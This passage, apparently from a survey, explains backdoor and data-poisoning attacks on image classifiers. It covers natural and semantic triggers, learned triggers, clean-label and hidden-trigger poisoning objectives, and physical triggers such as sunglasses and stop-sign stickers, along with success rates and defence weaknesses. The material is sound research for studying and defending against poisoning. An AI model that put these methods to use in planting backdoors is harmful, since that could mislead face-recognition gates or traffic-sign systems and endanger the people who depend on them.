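Clean accuracy was between 90% and 94% with the filters and between 86% and 96% with the expressions.

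These results rest on very few photographs. Sarkar and colleagues tested each expression on ten, so one photograph changes the ASR by ten percentage points and accounts for the apparent fall for narrowed eyes. The rates for the filters match fractions such as 18/19 and 13/19, so there were probably about 20 test photographs per filter. The poisoning rates for the expressions are also hard to compare with those of other attacks. The training set had 20 to 22 genuine photographs of each of ten people and at most 20 poisoned ones, so at most about 9% of it was poisoned. The stated poisoning rate of 50% makes sense only as a share of the photographs labelled with the target's name.

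By the narrow definition, only the natural expressions are semantic. On the broad definition, the filters are too.

### Searching existing collections for triggers

CelebA was the only dataset Sarkar and colleagues found with labels for both identity and expression. In *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) automated the search for suitable pictures so that researchers could study backdoors based on real objects without staging thousands of photographs. An earlier dataset of this kind, with only ten classes and about 3,000 pictures, had taken months to assemble.

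Their method starts from a collection of pictures whose labels list every object in each picture. It turns the collection into a graph in which each kind of object is a point and a line joins two kinds that appear together, weighted by the number of pictures they share. A good trigger appears often and with many different objects, so the method looks for points that are central to the graph. One measure it uses counts an object's lines. Another, called betweenness, counts how often the object lies on the shortest route between two others.

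The attacker next chooses the classes to poison from among the trigger's neighbours. Suppose the trigger is a pencil, which appears with desks, notebooks and glasses. If many of the pictures of desks also show notebooks, the network may link the false label with the notebook instead of the pencil. The method therefore ignores lines that stand for fewer than 15 pictures and looks for a large set of neighbours with no remaining lines between them. Finding the largest such set is too slow for big graphs, so the method uses an approximation. The attacker then takes the pictures that show one of these objects with the trigger and relabels them as the target class.

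Wenger and colleagues kept only candidate triggers with at least five poisonable classes, each with 200 clean pictures and 50 containing the trigger. Many candidates met this requirement in both ImageNet and Open Images, two large public image collections. In Open Images, jeans could serve as a trigger for guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas, horses and four other classes. In ImageNet, a chain-link fence could serve for tigers, cougars and Arctic foxes, presumably because many of the photographs were taken in zoos.

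The backdoors worked, but much less well than a patch trigger does. The results are averages for the three most central triggers in Open Images, with 20% of the training data poisoned.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 79% | 0% |
| Backdoor, with overlapping classes left in | 58% | 63% |
| Backdoor, full method | 72% | 68% |

A seven-point loss of clean accuracy, far more than *BadNets* caused, is enough to make a customer suspicious. For comparison, Wenger and colleagues cite a hand-made dataset that used a bright sticker as the trigger and reached 89% clean accuracy and an attack success rate (ASR) of 84% at the same poisoning rate. The sticker looked the same in every picture, whereas jeans vary in cut and colour and may be mostly out of view when worn by a guitarist.

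### What a recognisable trigger costs the attacker

Suitable pictures can be scarce, as the racing-stripe and expression experiments show. The attacker in the running example poisons 500 photographs, but CIFAR-10 has only 21 cars with racing stripes. CelebA has at most 35 photographs of any one person, and Sarkar and colleagues had to split these between training and testing, and between clean and poisoned examples.

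Recent image-editing models remove this limit for attackers willing to alter the file. *Beyond Corner Patches* describes an attack on federated learning that uses MGIE, a model that edits photographs according to written instructions. The attacker has MGIE add a realistic attribute to a clean photograph, such as black sunglasses on a person's face, so that it blends into the scene. In the traffic-sign version, MGIE adds a small blue cap above the sign. The attacker gives all the edited pictures the same false label and also replaces the normal training procedure, so the attack is training-controlled, like the one on racing stripes. Attackers can make as many triggered pictures as they want this way, but they lose the main advantage of unedited pictures, which contain no alteration for a detector to find.

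Ordinary inputs can also contain a semantic trigger by chance and activate the backdoor. People often smile in photographs, for example, whereas a white square almost never appears in the corner of one by accident. Wenger and colleagues discarded triggers such as "human hand" and "woman" for this reason. They kept jeans, although a photograph of a friend playing the guitar in jeans might activate that backdoor.

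The usual measurements can miss this problem. Sarkar and colleagues trained and tested for clean accuracy on faces without the trigger expression, so their figures leave out innocent travellers whom a passport gate would mistake for the target because they smiled. A rarer feature causes fewer of these errors. If cars with racing stripes are as rare among test pictures as in CIFAR-10, misclassifying all of them lowers overall accuracy by about 0.04 percentage points. An attacker who wants full control over when the trigger appears can choose an object that only the attacker owns, or a rare combination of objects, but then has to make the training pictures.

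The feature may also already be associated with another label. Suppose the attacker relabels 21 striped cars as birds, but the victim has another 63 striped cars with correct labels. Three out of four striped cars are then labelled as cars, and the network can reduce its loss more by ignoring the stripes than by linking them with "bird". In federated learning, honest participants keep training the model after the attack, so their correctly labelled examples can continue to weaken the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, calls this dilution the biggest limitation of semantic attacks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car backdoor. They suspected that green cars were closer to the honest participants' data, so those participants' updates overwrote the green-car backdoor.

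Experimenters often keep pictures with the trigger feature out of honest participants' training data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave all such pictures to the attacker. They report that the attack also succeeds when honest participants have similar pictures, but that the backdoor disappears from the model sooner. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) removed the striped-wall pictures from the participants' training data and the test set to keep the trigger unique. A real attacker could not control other participants' data in this way, so the published success rates for natural features are probably too high.

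### Is it a backdoor or a feature?

A semantic trigger is hard to find because it resembles the regularities that a network is supposed to learn. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) generalises this point. Many defences treat poisoned samples as outliers, an idea from robust statistics, which tries to find the few corrupted points in a dataset. But robust statistics relies on knowing something about the clean data, for instance that they follow a bell curve, and nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

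Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a backdoor trigger cannot be distinguished from an ordinary feature from the dataset alone. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and kept the label "cat". A network trained on this dataset tended to classify other things as cats when they had hats on. But a dataset could also contain many cats in hats without any attack. Two datasets could be identical in every pixel and label, even if one came from a photographer who likes cats in hats and the other from an attacker. An algorithm that receives only the dataset has to give the same answer for both, so it either wrongly flags the photographer's dataset or misses the attacker's.

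In another example, nobody had tampered with the data. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else could make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". Earlier researchers had found that antlers make CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to label an image "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that such cases are common, with 315 natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models from the internet. Scanners designed for planted backdoors could detect at most 65 of them.

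Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with these examples, not a formal proof, and the claim applies only to a defender who assumes nothing about the data. Someone who knows what birds look like can see that a striped car labelled "bird" is wrong, whatever the statistics of the dataset. The argument is therefore strongest for clean-label triggers like the hats. However, the pasted hats look only somewhat realistic, and the researchers concede that fooling people would require better editing.

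A defender can also assume that a planted trigger has little in common with the class it leads to. *EX-RAY* (2021) uses this assumption to check triggers that a scanner has recovered by trigger inversion. The check is needed because scanners that look only for small triggers miss large natural objects, while those that allow large triggers produce many false alarms, since a big enough piece of a dog makes any network classify the image as "dog". In a test on the composite attack, the recovered trigger had wheels and other car features but led to "bird", so the method correctly classified it as planted. An attacker could presumably get around this by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class.

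### The strongest-feature assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of a picture, and its support as the set of training examples that have it. To measure strength, they use the margin, which is the score of the labelled class minus the highest other score. Let g(k) be the average margin on examples with the feature when the network has trained on exactly k other examples with it. The strength is the effect of one more:

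s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

In the white-square example, a photograph of a dog labelled "truck" at first scores 2 for "truck" and 9 for "dog", a margin of −7. Once the network has learned the shortcut, the scores are 12 and 9, a margin of +3. If 500 poisoned photographs produce this 10-point rise, the average strength is 0.02 per photograph.

For a trigger with p examples, the assumption is that

s_trigger(αp) ≥ δ + s_φ(αp)

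for every other feature φ that also has p examples. Here α is the fraction of the dataset on which each network trains, and δ is a positive gap. The justification is that the margin on triggered examples starts low without poisoned data and ends high if the attack works, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. This does not guarantee that the steep part is at αp, or that no honest feature is steeper.

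To check the assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 in eight ways, with artificial triggers such as a single black pixel. For each, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data and estimated how much every training picture affected the margin on every other. They then calculated how well trigger strength separated poisoned pictures from clean ones, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The score was at least 97% for seven of the attacks, but only 60.9% for the eighth, which had a poisoning rate of 5%. Half of that dataset contained about 1,250 poisoned pictures, so the network had already learned the trigger and one more poisoned picture made no difference. When they trained on 30% of the data, the score rose to 99.3%.

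Their detector looks for groups of pictures that strongly reinforce one another and, in most of the tests, removes the 10% of the data with the highest scores. Before the removal, networks classified between 11% and 76% of triggered pictures correctly, depending on the attack. Afterwards, they classified between 83% and 85% correctly for all eight attacks, but their accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

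Khaddaj and colleagues did not run the detector on their own hats, so we have to infer from the definitions whether semantic triggers satisfy the assumption. A rare feature that appears only in poisoned pictures, like the racing stripes, has a good chance of satisfying it, because its examples all have the same false label and each one helps the network predict the others. But Khaddaj and colleagues also describe a rare breed of dog as a strong feature, because a few extra pictures quickly improve accuracy on that breed. A breed with 20 pictures might be as strong a feature as the stripes on 20 cars.

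Common features are less likely to satisfy the assumption, because they also appear in unpoisoned pictures. Suppose that 500 photographs of people in sunglasses are poisoned with the attacker's label and another 500 are labelled correctly, and that each extra poisoned photograph raises the margin on the other poisoned ones by 0.02 and lowers it on the correct ones by 0.02, while each extra correct photograph does the opposite. The average effect of an extra photograph across all 1,000 is then zero, because the two kinds are equally common. With 750 poisoned photographs and 250 correct ones, it is 0.005, a quarter of the strength of a trigger that appears only in poisoned pictures. The detector might still find the poisoned photographs, since it searches for groups of pictures rather than for sunglasses, but the assumption no longer guarantees that it will.

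Another problem is that the triggers Wenger and colleagues found needed a poisoning rate of 20%, four times the rate at which the black-pixel test first failed, so one more picture of jeans may have little effect. A defender could train on smaller samples, as Khaddaj and colleagues did, but those researchers knew which pictures were poisoned and could see that their first attempt had failed.

If a natural feature is stronger than the planted one, the detector removes the clean examples first. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this, arguing that the stronger feature would make a better backdoor and that there is no reason to target the weaker one instead. That is reasonable if the aim is to make the network hard to manipulate by any means. It is less helpful for finding out whether a supplier tampered with the data, since the detector may discard photographs of tennis balls and leave the attacker's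 pictures in place.

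## Manually designed and learned triggers

An attacker chooses a manually designed trigger without consulting any data or model, while a learned trigger comes from an optimisation that uses one or both. For example, a tennis ball misleads ordinary ImageNet classifiers even though nobody planted it as a trigger, and an attacker can search for similar patterns instead of inventing one.

Manually designed triggers include the white square, Chen and colleagues' Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise, and the ramp, which is extra brightness that increases steadily from one side of the picture to the other. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) uses enlarged four-by-four grids of random colours, which also count as manually designed because no data or model influenced the colours.

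A network learns to connect such a pattern with "truck" only from the poisoned samples, and it learns the connection less readily when those samples are correctly labelled. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) added a patch only to CIFAR-10 pictures of the target class and kept their labels. They had to poison about 70% of the class before the ASR passed 90%. By then, accuracy on clean pictures of that class had dropped from 94% to about 85%, which a defender could notice by comparing classes. They attribute these results to the arbitrary choice of trigger, and compute the trigger instead.

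### What the attacker minimises

In its general form, the search for a learned trigger t is a minimisation problem:

min over t of Σᵢ [ L(F(xᵢ + t), c) + λ D(xᵢ, xᵢ + t) ]

Here xᵢ is a picture, c the target class, F a network and L the same loss as in training. The first term measures the attack's effect, and is small when F gives triggered pictures a high score for the target class. The second term penalizes conspicuous triggers. D measures how far the triggered picture is from the original, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose one candidate trigger has an average loss of 0.1 and a distance of 40, and another a loss of 0.5 and a distance of 10. With λ = 0.01 the totals are 0.5 and 0.6, so the attacker chooses the first trigger, which is stronger but easier to see. Raising λ to 0.02 changes the totals to 0.9 and 0.7, so the attacker chooses the second. Many attackers replace the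 penalty with a fixed limit, such as a maximum change of 16 out of 255 in any brightness value.

Wu and colleagues' general formula for backdoor attacks has a third term, which keeps the model accurate on clean inputs. A poison-only attacker can usually leave this term out, because the victim's own training already keeps the model accurate on those inputs.

Learning a trigger is difficult because it must work on the network that the victim will train on the poisoned data. That network does not exist when the attacker computes the trigger, and it would change with the trigger. Some attackers use a surrogate model trained beforehand. Others estimate how the poison will affect training, or control the training themselves.

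### One change for every picture

If F is a network trained on clean data, the solution is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern that pushes most pictures towards one class, whatever they show. An ordinary adversarial example instead uses a change computed for one picture. AdvDoor, an attack from 2021, uses a universal perturbation as its trigger. *Hide and Seek* (2022), a study of how stealthy attacks are, notes that AdvDoor's trigger is "claimed" to be too small for people to notice.

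*Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) repeats an argument for this choice, that strengthening a flaw the model already has is easier than implanting a new one. In the white-square example, the dog's truck score starts 7 points behind, and training on the poisoned samples has to make up the whole gap. If a perturbation already adds 5 points, training has to add only a little over 2.

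Tests partly support this. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) describes universal perturbations as more effective than a 3 × 3 square in an attack like *BadNets*. *Clean Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020) used them after an existing clean-label method reached an ASR of only 1.1% on UCF-101, a dataset of human action videos. Its attack also perturbs the target-class videos so that the network relies more on the trigger.

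The attacker usually needs a surrogate model trained on the victim's whole training set, but someone who supplies only part of the data does not have the rest. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks* replaces the surrogate with CLIP, a public model that matches images with text descriptions.

Zeng, Pan and colleagues reduced the requirement in a different way. Their attacker has examples of the target class and knows the general task, such as face recognition, but not the other classes. The attacker trains a surrogate on public pictures of other things, briefly trains it further on the target class, and then solves

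min over t of Σ L(F(x + t), c), with no value of t larger than 16

where the sum runs only over pictures x that already belong to the target class. The optimisation therefore never pushes a dog across the boundary into "truck". It makes trucks score even higher as trucks, and the resulting pattern is something like a concentrate of the features that the surrogate uses to recognise trucks. The attacker adds it to a few truck photographs and leaves their labels alone.

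Poisoning 25 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures, or 0.05%, gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.4%. At the same poisoning rate, a patch reached 2.6% with correct labels and 88.1% with false ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, 50 poisoned pictures out of 100,000 gave an ASR of 85.8%, while earlier clean-label attacks that could redirect every class reached at most 1.7%. On a set of celebrity faces, three poisoned pictures gave 99.9%. These figures depend on the attacker tripling the trigger's strength after training, to at most 48 brightness levels, on the assumption that people check incoming pictures less carefully than training data.

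The trigger also transferred well between architectures (network designs). Zeng, Pan and colleagues tried all nine pairings of three architectures as surrogate and victim, and the ASR ranged from 82% to 100%. Matching the architectures did not always give the best result. They argue that the trigger transfers because the direction towards the middle of a class depends mostly on the pictures in that class, whereas the boundaries between classes differ more between networks.

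### Optimised pictures with hand-made triggers

Other clean-label attacks optimise the poisoned pictures but leave the trigger as the attacker drew it. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, used a black-and-white pattern in the corner. Their idea was to make the rest of the picture harder to classify, so that the network would have to rely on the pattern. For each picture x with its correct label y, they looked for a nearby picture x′ that a surrogate gets wrong:

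max over x′ of L(F(x′), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

They then added the trigger. They set ε, the limit on the change to each picture, to 300, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Spread evenly over the 3,072 brightness values of a CIFAR-10 picture, this changes each value by about 5. They also tried blending pictures of two classes with a generative model, which worked less well, perhaps because the results were blurry. The network can learn a weak link to the trigger from a picture with few clear features, but the strong features of a real test picture outweigh that link.

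Without these alterations, poisoning a quarter of the target class gave an ASR above 50% for only one of the ten classes. With them, poisoning 75 pictures (0.15% of the training set) was enough to pass 50% for half of the classes. During training, the loss on the poisoned pictures was low with the trigger and stayed high without it, which shows that the network relied on the trigger. Turner and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and has similar data. When they computed the alterations on a very different architecture trained on another dataset, the attack was weaker but still worked far better than without the alterations.

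Saha and colleagues kept the trigger out of the training data altogether. Their attack relies on internal features, the values that a network computes in its middle layers before it decides on a class. Let x be a photograph of a truck, s a photograph of a dog with the trigger patch, and f(·) the internal features. The attacker looks for a picture z that solves

min over z of ‖f(z) − f(s)‖², subject to ‖z − x‖∞ < ε

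In feature collision, a poisoned training image looks like a truck to a person and is correctly labeled as one, but in the network's middle layers it resembles a dog with a patch. When the victim trains the final layer to classify this image as a truck, the decision boundary moves, and the network also classifies real dogs with the patch as trucks.

With 400 such pictures, about 1.8% of the training set, the ASR was 69.3% in a 20-class task. In a 1,000-class task, the ASR was 36% with 400 pictures and 63% with 1,000. However, the attacker must know which pretrained network the victim starts from, and the victim must leave most of it unchanged. In a two-class test where the victim retrained the last three layers instead of one, accuracy on the triggered pictures recovered from 50% to 65%. Saha and colleagues did not test whether the poison transfers to another architecture.

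### Predicting how the victim will train

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, wanted a hidden trigger that would survive when the victim trains a network from scratch. The trigger p is again a hand-made colourful patch, and the attacker optimises small changes δᵢ to correctly labelled pictures:

min over δ of Σ L(F(x + p; Θ(δ)), c), where Θ(δ) = arg min over Θ of Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; Θ), yᵢ)

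The second half describes the victim's training, which produces weights Θ(δ) that depend on the poison. The first half sets the goal that a model with those weights classifies patched pictures of one source class, such as dogs, as the target class. Solving this exactly would require tracing every pixel's effect through an entire training run, which is impractical.

Souri and colleagues used an approximation called gradient matching. A gradient is a list with one number per weight, and it determines how a training step adjusts the weights. Let g₁ be the average gradient from the poisoned pictures with their honest labels, and g₂ the gradient that would directly teach the network to call a patched dog a truck. The attacker minimises

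A = 1 − (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. For a network with two weights and gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3), A = 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Training on the innocent-looking pictures would then change this network in nearly the same direction as training on openly mislabelled ones.

The attack also chooses the images with the largest gradients to poison and periodically retrains the surrogate on the poisoned data. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) was 85.3% when the surrogate and victim had the same architecture, compared with 34% without these two steps. Poison computed on a single surrogate transferred poorly to other architectures, with ASRs of 29% and 32%. Using several different kinds of surrogate raised the ASR to between 42% and 70%. With 0.05% of ImageNet poisoned, the ASR was 44%.

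Souri and colleagues also retested the two earlier attacks on networks trained from scratch. With 1% of the data poisoned and every change limited to 16 brightness levels, both averaged an ASR of about 4%. Turner and colleagues had reported success with an equally faint trigger in 300 training pictures (0.6%), but they repeated it in all four corners and showed it at full strength at test time. Clean-label results seem to depend a good deal on such details.

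All three of these attacks use a manually designed trigger, even though an optimiser produces the poisoned samples. In Wu and colleagues' scheme, the optimisation affects how the attacker alters the samples, not g₁, the function that makes the trigger. A defender therefore needs to know which part of an "optimised" attack was optimised. A hidden trigger leaves no repeated pattern in the training data, but it is still a plain coloured patch when it appears in an input.

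### Training the trigger and the victim together

An attacker who controls the training does not need a surrogate. *LIRA: Learnable, Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attacks* (2021) considers customers who outsource training, as *BadNets* did. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks, LIRA trains a second network, called a generator, to produce a trigger that is both effective and invisible.

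*Marksman Backdoor* (2022) describes such joint training. The generator takes a picture and a class chosen by the attacker, and returns a triggered picture that the classifier should assign to that class. The classifier learns to minimise a weighted sum of its losses on clean and triggered pictures. Meanwhile, the generator learns to make triggers that the current classifier responds to, with a penalty on large triggers. The trigger and the classifier adapt to each other, as also happens when a generator computes a different pattern for every input.

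This is easier than any poison-only attack because the model F in the objective is the victim model itself, but it is not pure data poisoning.

A generator does not have to be trained with the victim, however. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FFCBA*, trained theirs against a surrogate that never changes and then used it only to poison data, with correct labels. Their attack plants a backdoor for every class at once, so the attacker can choose the output later. The generator's objective is

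α L_output + β L_latent + γ L_visual

This is the general objective with the attack's effect split into two terms. The first term rewards triggered pictures that the surrogate assigns to the chosen class, and the second rewards internal features close to that class's average. The third term penalises a low PSNR. In a test of the weights, raising the penalty's weight, γ, from 0 to 0.75 improved one version's PSNR from 21.3 to 33.5 dB while its ASR stayed at 99.99%.

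Yin and colleagues poisoned 0.4% of the data, which on CIFAR-10 would be 20 pictures per class, and reached an ASR above 99% on three datasets. One version of their attack, FSBA, trains the generator for each class only on pictures from that class. This is quick, but the ASR fell to 62% in the worst pairing of different architectures. The other version, FMBA, first trains on pictures from all the other classes, so the trigger has to override many kinds of unrelated content. Its ASR stayed above 99% on every architecture they tried. The *Narcissus* attack, which they extended to many target classes for comparison, had an average ASR of only 11%.

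### What optimisation buys and what it costs

The table compares the poison-only attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker optimises | What the attacker needs | Poisoning rate | ASR | ASR on other architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | The poisoned pictures | Data from all classes, a similar network | 0.15% | Over 50% for half of the classes | Lower, but still effective |
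| Saha and colleagues | The poisoned pictures | The victim's pretrained network | About 1.8% | 69% | Not tested |
| Souri and colleagues | The poisoned pictures | Data from all classes, one or more surrogates | 1% | 85% | 29–32% with one surrogate, 42–70% with several |
| Zeng, Pan and colleagues | The trigger | Target-class data, related public pictures | 0.05% | 97% | 82–100% |
| Yin and colleagues | The trigger generator | The dataset, a surrogate | 0.4% | Over 99% | 62–99% (FSBA), over 99% (FMBA) |

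The rows are not directly comparable because the tasks differ and the attacks of Saha and Souri use a single source class. Still, the attacks that learned the trigger itself needed less poisoned data than Souri and colleagues' attack and lost less effectiveness when the architecture changed. A manual trigger needs no surrogate model, so it avoids the loss caused by a poor surrogate, which FSBA shows can be large.

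A learned trigger also depends on the constraints in the optimisation objective. The *Narcissus* objective limited only how far each value could change. The resulting trigger contained a lot of high-frequency noise, and a frequency detector caught every triggered picture. When Zeng, Pan and colleagues restricted the search to smooth patterns, the detection rate dropped to 59%. The smooth trigger had an ASR of 90%, but at a poisoning rate of 0.8%, sixteen times that used with the original trigger, and clean accuracy fell from 95.6% to 93.2%.

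The evidence is mixed on whether learned triggers are more fragile than hand-made ones when the victim shifts, shrinks or filters pictures. *Rethinking the Trigger* reports that a universal perturbation had a lower ASR when each picture was shrunk and padded back to size than when a network rebuilt the picture. But random flips and crops during training made Turner and colleagues' hand-made corner pattern almost useless until they copied it to all four corners, whereas the *Narcissus* results for a learned trigger already include such flips and crops. Sensitivity to preprocessing seems to depend more on where the trigger is and what the attacker prepared for than on whether it is learned.

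### A weakness the network already had

Unlike the white square, a learned trigger often affects a clean network. Yin and colleagues applied FMBA's triggers to two clean networks in a task with 100 classes, and the networks gave the attacker's chosen answer 30% and 27% of the time. Guessing would give about 1%, so a substantial part of the effect comes from features that ordinary training produces. Yin and colleagues present the result as proof that the attack needs poisoning, which is true, since poisoning raises the figure above 99%.

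This makes it less reliable to check a suspicious input by running it through a clean second network, which would have given the same output as the backdoored one on more than a quarter of these inputs.

Removing the backdoor is also harder. Zeng, Pan and colleagues tried a defence called I-BAU, which repeatedly searches for a pattern that fools the network and retrains the network to ignore it. In its designers' results, one round removes most backdoors of this kind. Against the *Narcissus* trigger, 100 rounds gave erratic results. Some of the patterns it found began to resemble objects from the training data before the trigger had stopped working, and clean accuracy fell as the network unlearned them. Zeng, Pan and colleagues conclude that the trigger is as persistent as the real features of the target class. Their evidence comes from one defence on one dataset, but the conclusion fits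 the way they constructed the trigger.

The size of the perturbation needed to fool a model may still help to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. *Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) computed universal perturbations for 240 models and found that backdoored models needed smaller changes than clean ones, because the search tends to find the shortcut that the poison created. Poisoning that strengthens an existing flaw should also shrink the required change, so in principle this comparison can expose a learned trigger too. However, it requires clean models to compare with, and the natural backdoors that Tao and colleagues found show that clean models can also have strong shortcuts. A defender who recovers a small, effective pattern therefore cannot tell from the pattern alone whether anyone planted it, although an attacker could exploit it either way.

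## Digital and physical triggers

The learned triggers in attacks such as *Narcissus* are digital, meaning that the attacker adds them by changing an image file. They suit an attacker who can upload the file, but a passport gate or a car takes its own pictures. To use a digital trigger there, the attacker would have to alter the picture between the camera and the model. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues consider this a strong assumption in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020). A physical trigger doesn't require this access, but the attacker loses control over how it looks in the picture.

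Many attacks add a digital trigger to the training data and then use a physical object to activate the backdoor. For example, an attacker can paste sunglasses onto faces in the training set and later wear a real pair.

### From the scene to the model

The camera's lens, its sensor and software change a picture before it reaches the network. These changes affect a faint pattern (which the attacker would have to print), a patch and an everyday object differently.

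| Step | Faint pattern | Patch | Everyday object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Fine detail merges | Shrinks and changes position | Shrinks, as ordinary objects in photographs do |
| Angle | Stretches and no longer lines up with the pixels | A square becomes lopsided | Shows a different side |
| Light | Contrast can fall below the camera's noise | Colours and contrast change | Colours change but the shape remains |
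| Lens | Blur cancels fine detail | Edges soften but the middle survives | Usually stays recognisable |
| Compression | Rounding removes weak detail | Edges pick up small errors | Changes little unless compression is heavy |
| Resizing | Averaging or skipping pixels destroys it | May shrink to a pixel or two | Survives if it fills enough of the picture |

Distance and resizing both shrink a physical trigger in an image, and their effects multiply. A Post-it note 7.6 centimetres wide covers about a tenth of the width of a 75-centimetre stop sign, so it is about 20 pixels wide in a photograph where the sign is 200 pixels wide. From four times as far away, the note is about 5 pixels wide. Shrinking that second photograph to a quarter of its width leaves little more than one pixel. Photographing the sign from 60 degrees to one side would also halve the note's apparent width.

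A faint pattern can disappear much sooner. Suppose a printed pattern makes alternate pixels 4 levels brighter and 4 levels darker. A blur that averages neighbouring pixels equally cancels this pattern completely. JPEG compression breaks the picture into wave patterns, as described for the frequency detector, and rounds each wave's strength to the nearest multiple of a step size. With a step of 20, a wave of strength 8 becomes 0, while one of strength 300 is unchanged. The steps are usually larger for high frequencies, where many faint triggers are.

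Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, also attribute the failure of blended triggers in real scenes to printing, materials and obstructions. Wenger and colleagues blurred, compressed and added noise to photographs of people wearing sunglasses or a bandana. Both triggers stayed effective even when these changes noticeably reduced accuracy on clean faces. Some of their smaller triggers became less effective as clean accuracy fell.

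A patch can also fail to activate the backdoor even when the camera records it clearly. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3 × 3 black-and-grey square in the corner as the trigger. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut the ASR from 100% to below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels also cut the ASR sharply, though brightening them made little difference. The networks had learned a particular pattern and position, and a photograph rarely reproduces both exactly.

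### Three kinds of test

Researchers use three tests to show that a trigger works, and the results are not interchangeable. In a digital test, they edit the trigger into an image and give the file directly to the network. In a print-and-recapture test, they print the edited image and photograph the print. This adds the effects of the printer and the camera, but the trigger is still drawn by software and lies flat on the paper. In a real-object test, they photograph a scene containing an object that serves as the trigger. The object can turn, cast a shadow or be partly hidden, and it may not look much like the trigger in the training data.

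*BadNets* included a very small real-object test alongside its digital one. Gu and colleagues trained a network on 8,612 pictures to find traffic signs and classify them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. They digitally added a sticker about the size of a Post-it note to signs in the pictures, using a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and relabelled the altered stop signs as speed limits. They scaled the sticker to each sign, so the network learned it at many sizes, but could not adjust it for the sign's angle. In the digital test, the network classified 90% to 94% of the altered stop signs as speed limits, depending on the sticker.

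They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This figure is the network's score for one photograph, not an ASR, so the test shows that the attack can work outdoors but not how often it does.

### Seven objects on ten faces

Wenger and colleagues report that an early test by Chen and colleagues, with glasses as triggers, gave mixed results on a small set of images. For their own study, Wenger and colleagues used ten volunteers and seven objects: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They photographed the volunteers indoors and outdoors, taking 535 clean pictures and 2,670 with a trigger.

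The attacker in this study supplies mislabelled photographs but does not control the training. Wenger and colleagues took three networks already trained to recognise faces and retrained the last two layers on photographs of the volunteers. Poisoned photographs made up 25% of the training set. Each volunteer served as the target in turn, and the table gives the average ASR across targets.

| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
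|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% |

Without a trigger, the networks gave the target's name about 10% of the time, as they should when one person in ten is the target. Clean accuracy was at least 90% with every object except the earrings, which reduced it to 63% on DenseNet. The paper says every trigger except the earrings exceeded 90%, but white tape on DenseNet did not.

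Wenger and colleagues reported that these attacks required poisoning 15% to 25% of the training data, much more than the 1% in the running example. In a harder test, they added the ten volunteers to a collection of 65 public figures, changed the target to one of the public figures, and poisoned a quarter of the photographs the attacker contributed. The ASR was 97% to 100% for the sunglasses, tattoos and bandana, 85% for the dots and 68% for the tape.

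The earrings did badly because of where people wear them. When Wenger and colleagues used editing software to move the earrings to the middle of the face, the ASR on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. Moving the bandana and the sunglasses down to the neck lowered their ASR to 72% and 81%. Maps of the regions that influenced the network's decisions showed that it still relied mainly on the face, even in pictures with earrings. A network that gets little information from the edge of the picture must fit the false labels some other way. Wenger and colleagues believe that it links the labels with facial features in the poisoned photographs, and then misclassifies clean faces with similar features.

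This explanation also helps account for an odd result on DenseNet, where sunglasses at the neck had an ASR of 100% but clean accuracy was only 82%. If a network labels too many faces as the target, its ASR rises even when it has not learned the trigger well, so a high ASR with low clean accuracy is poor evidence of a working backdoor.

Another weakness of physical triggers is that other people own similar objects, which can activate the backdoor by accident. Wenger and colleagues photographed the volunteers in 26 common accessories, including hats, scarves and masks. More than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. The sunglasses backdoor was more selective: the accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses activated it at all. This was because three volunteers wore ordinary glasses in the clean training pictures.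 When the researchers removed those three people and retrained the networks, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time.

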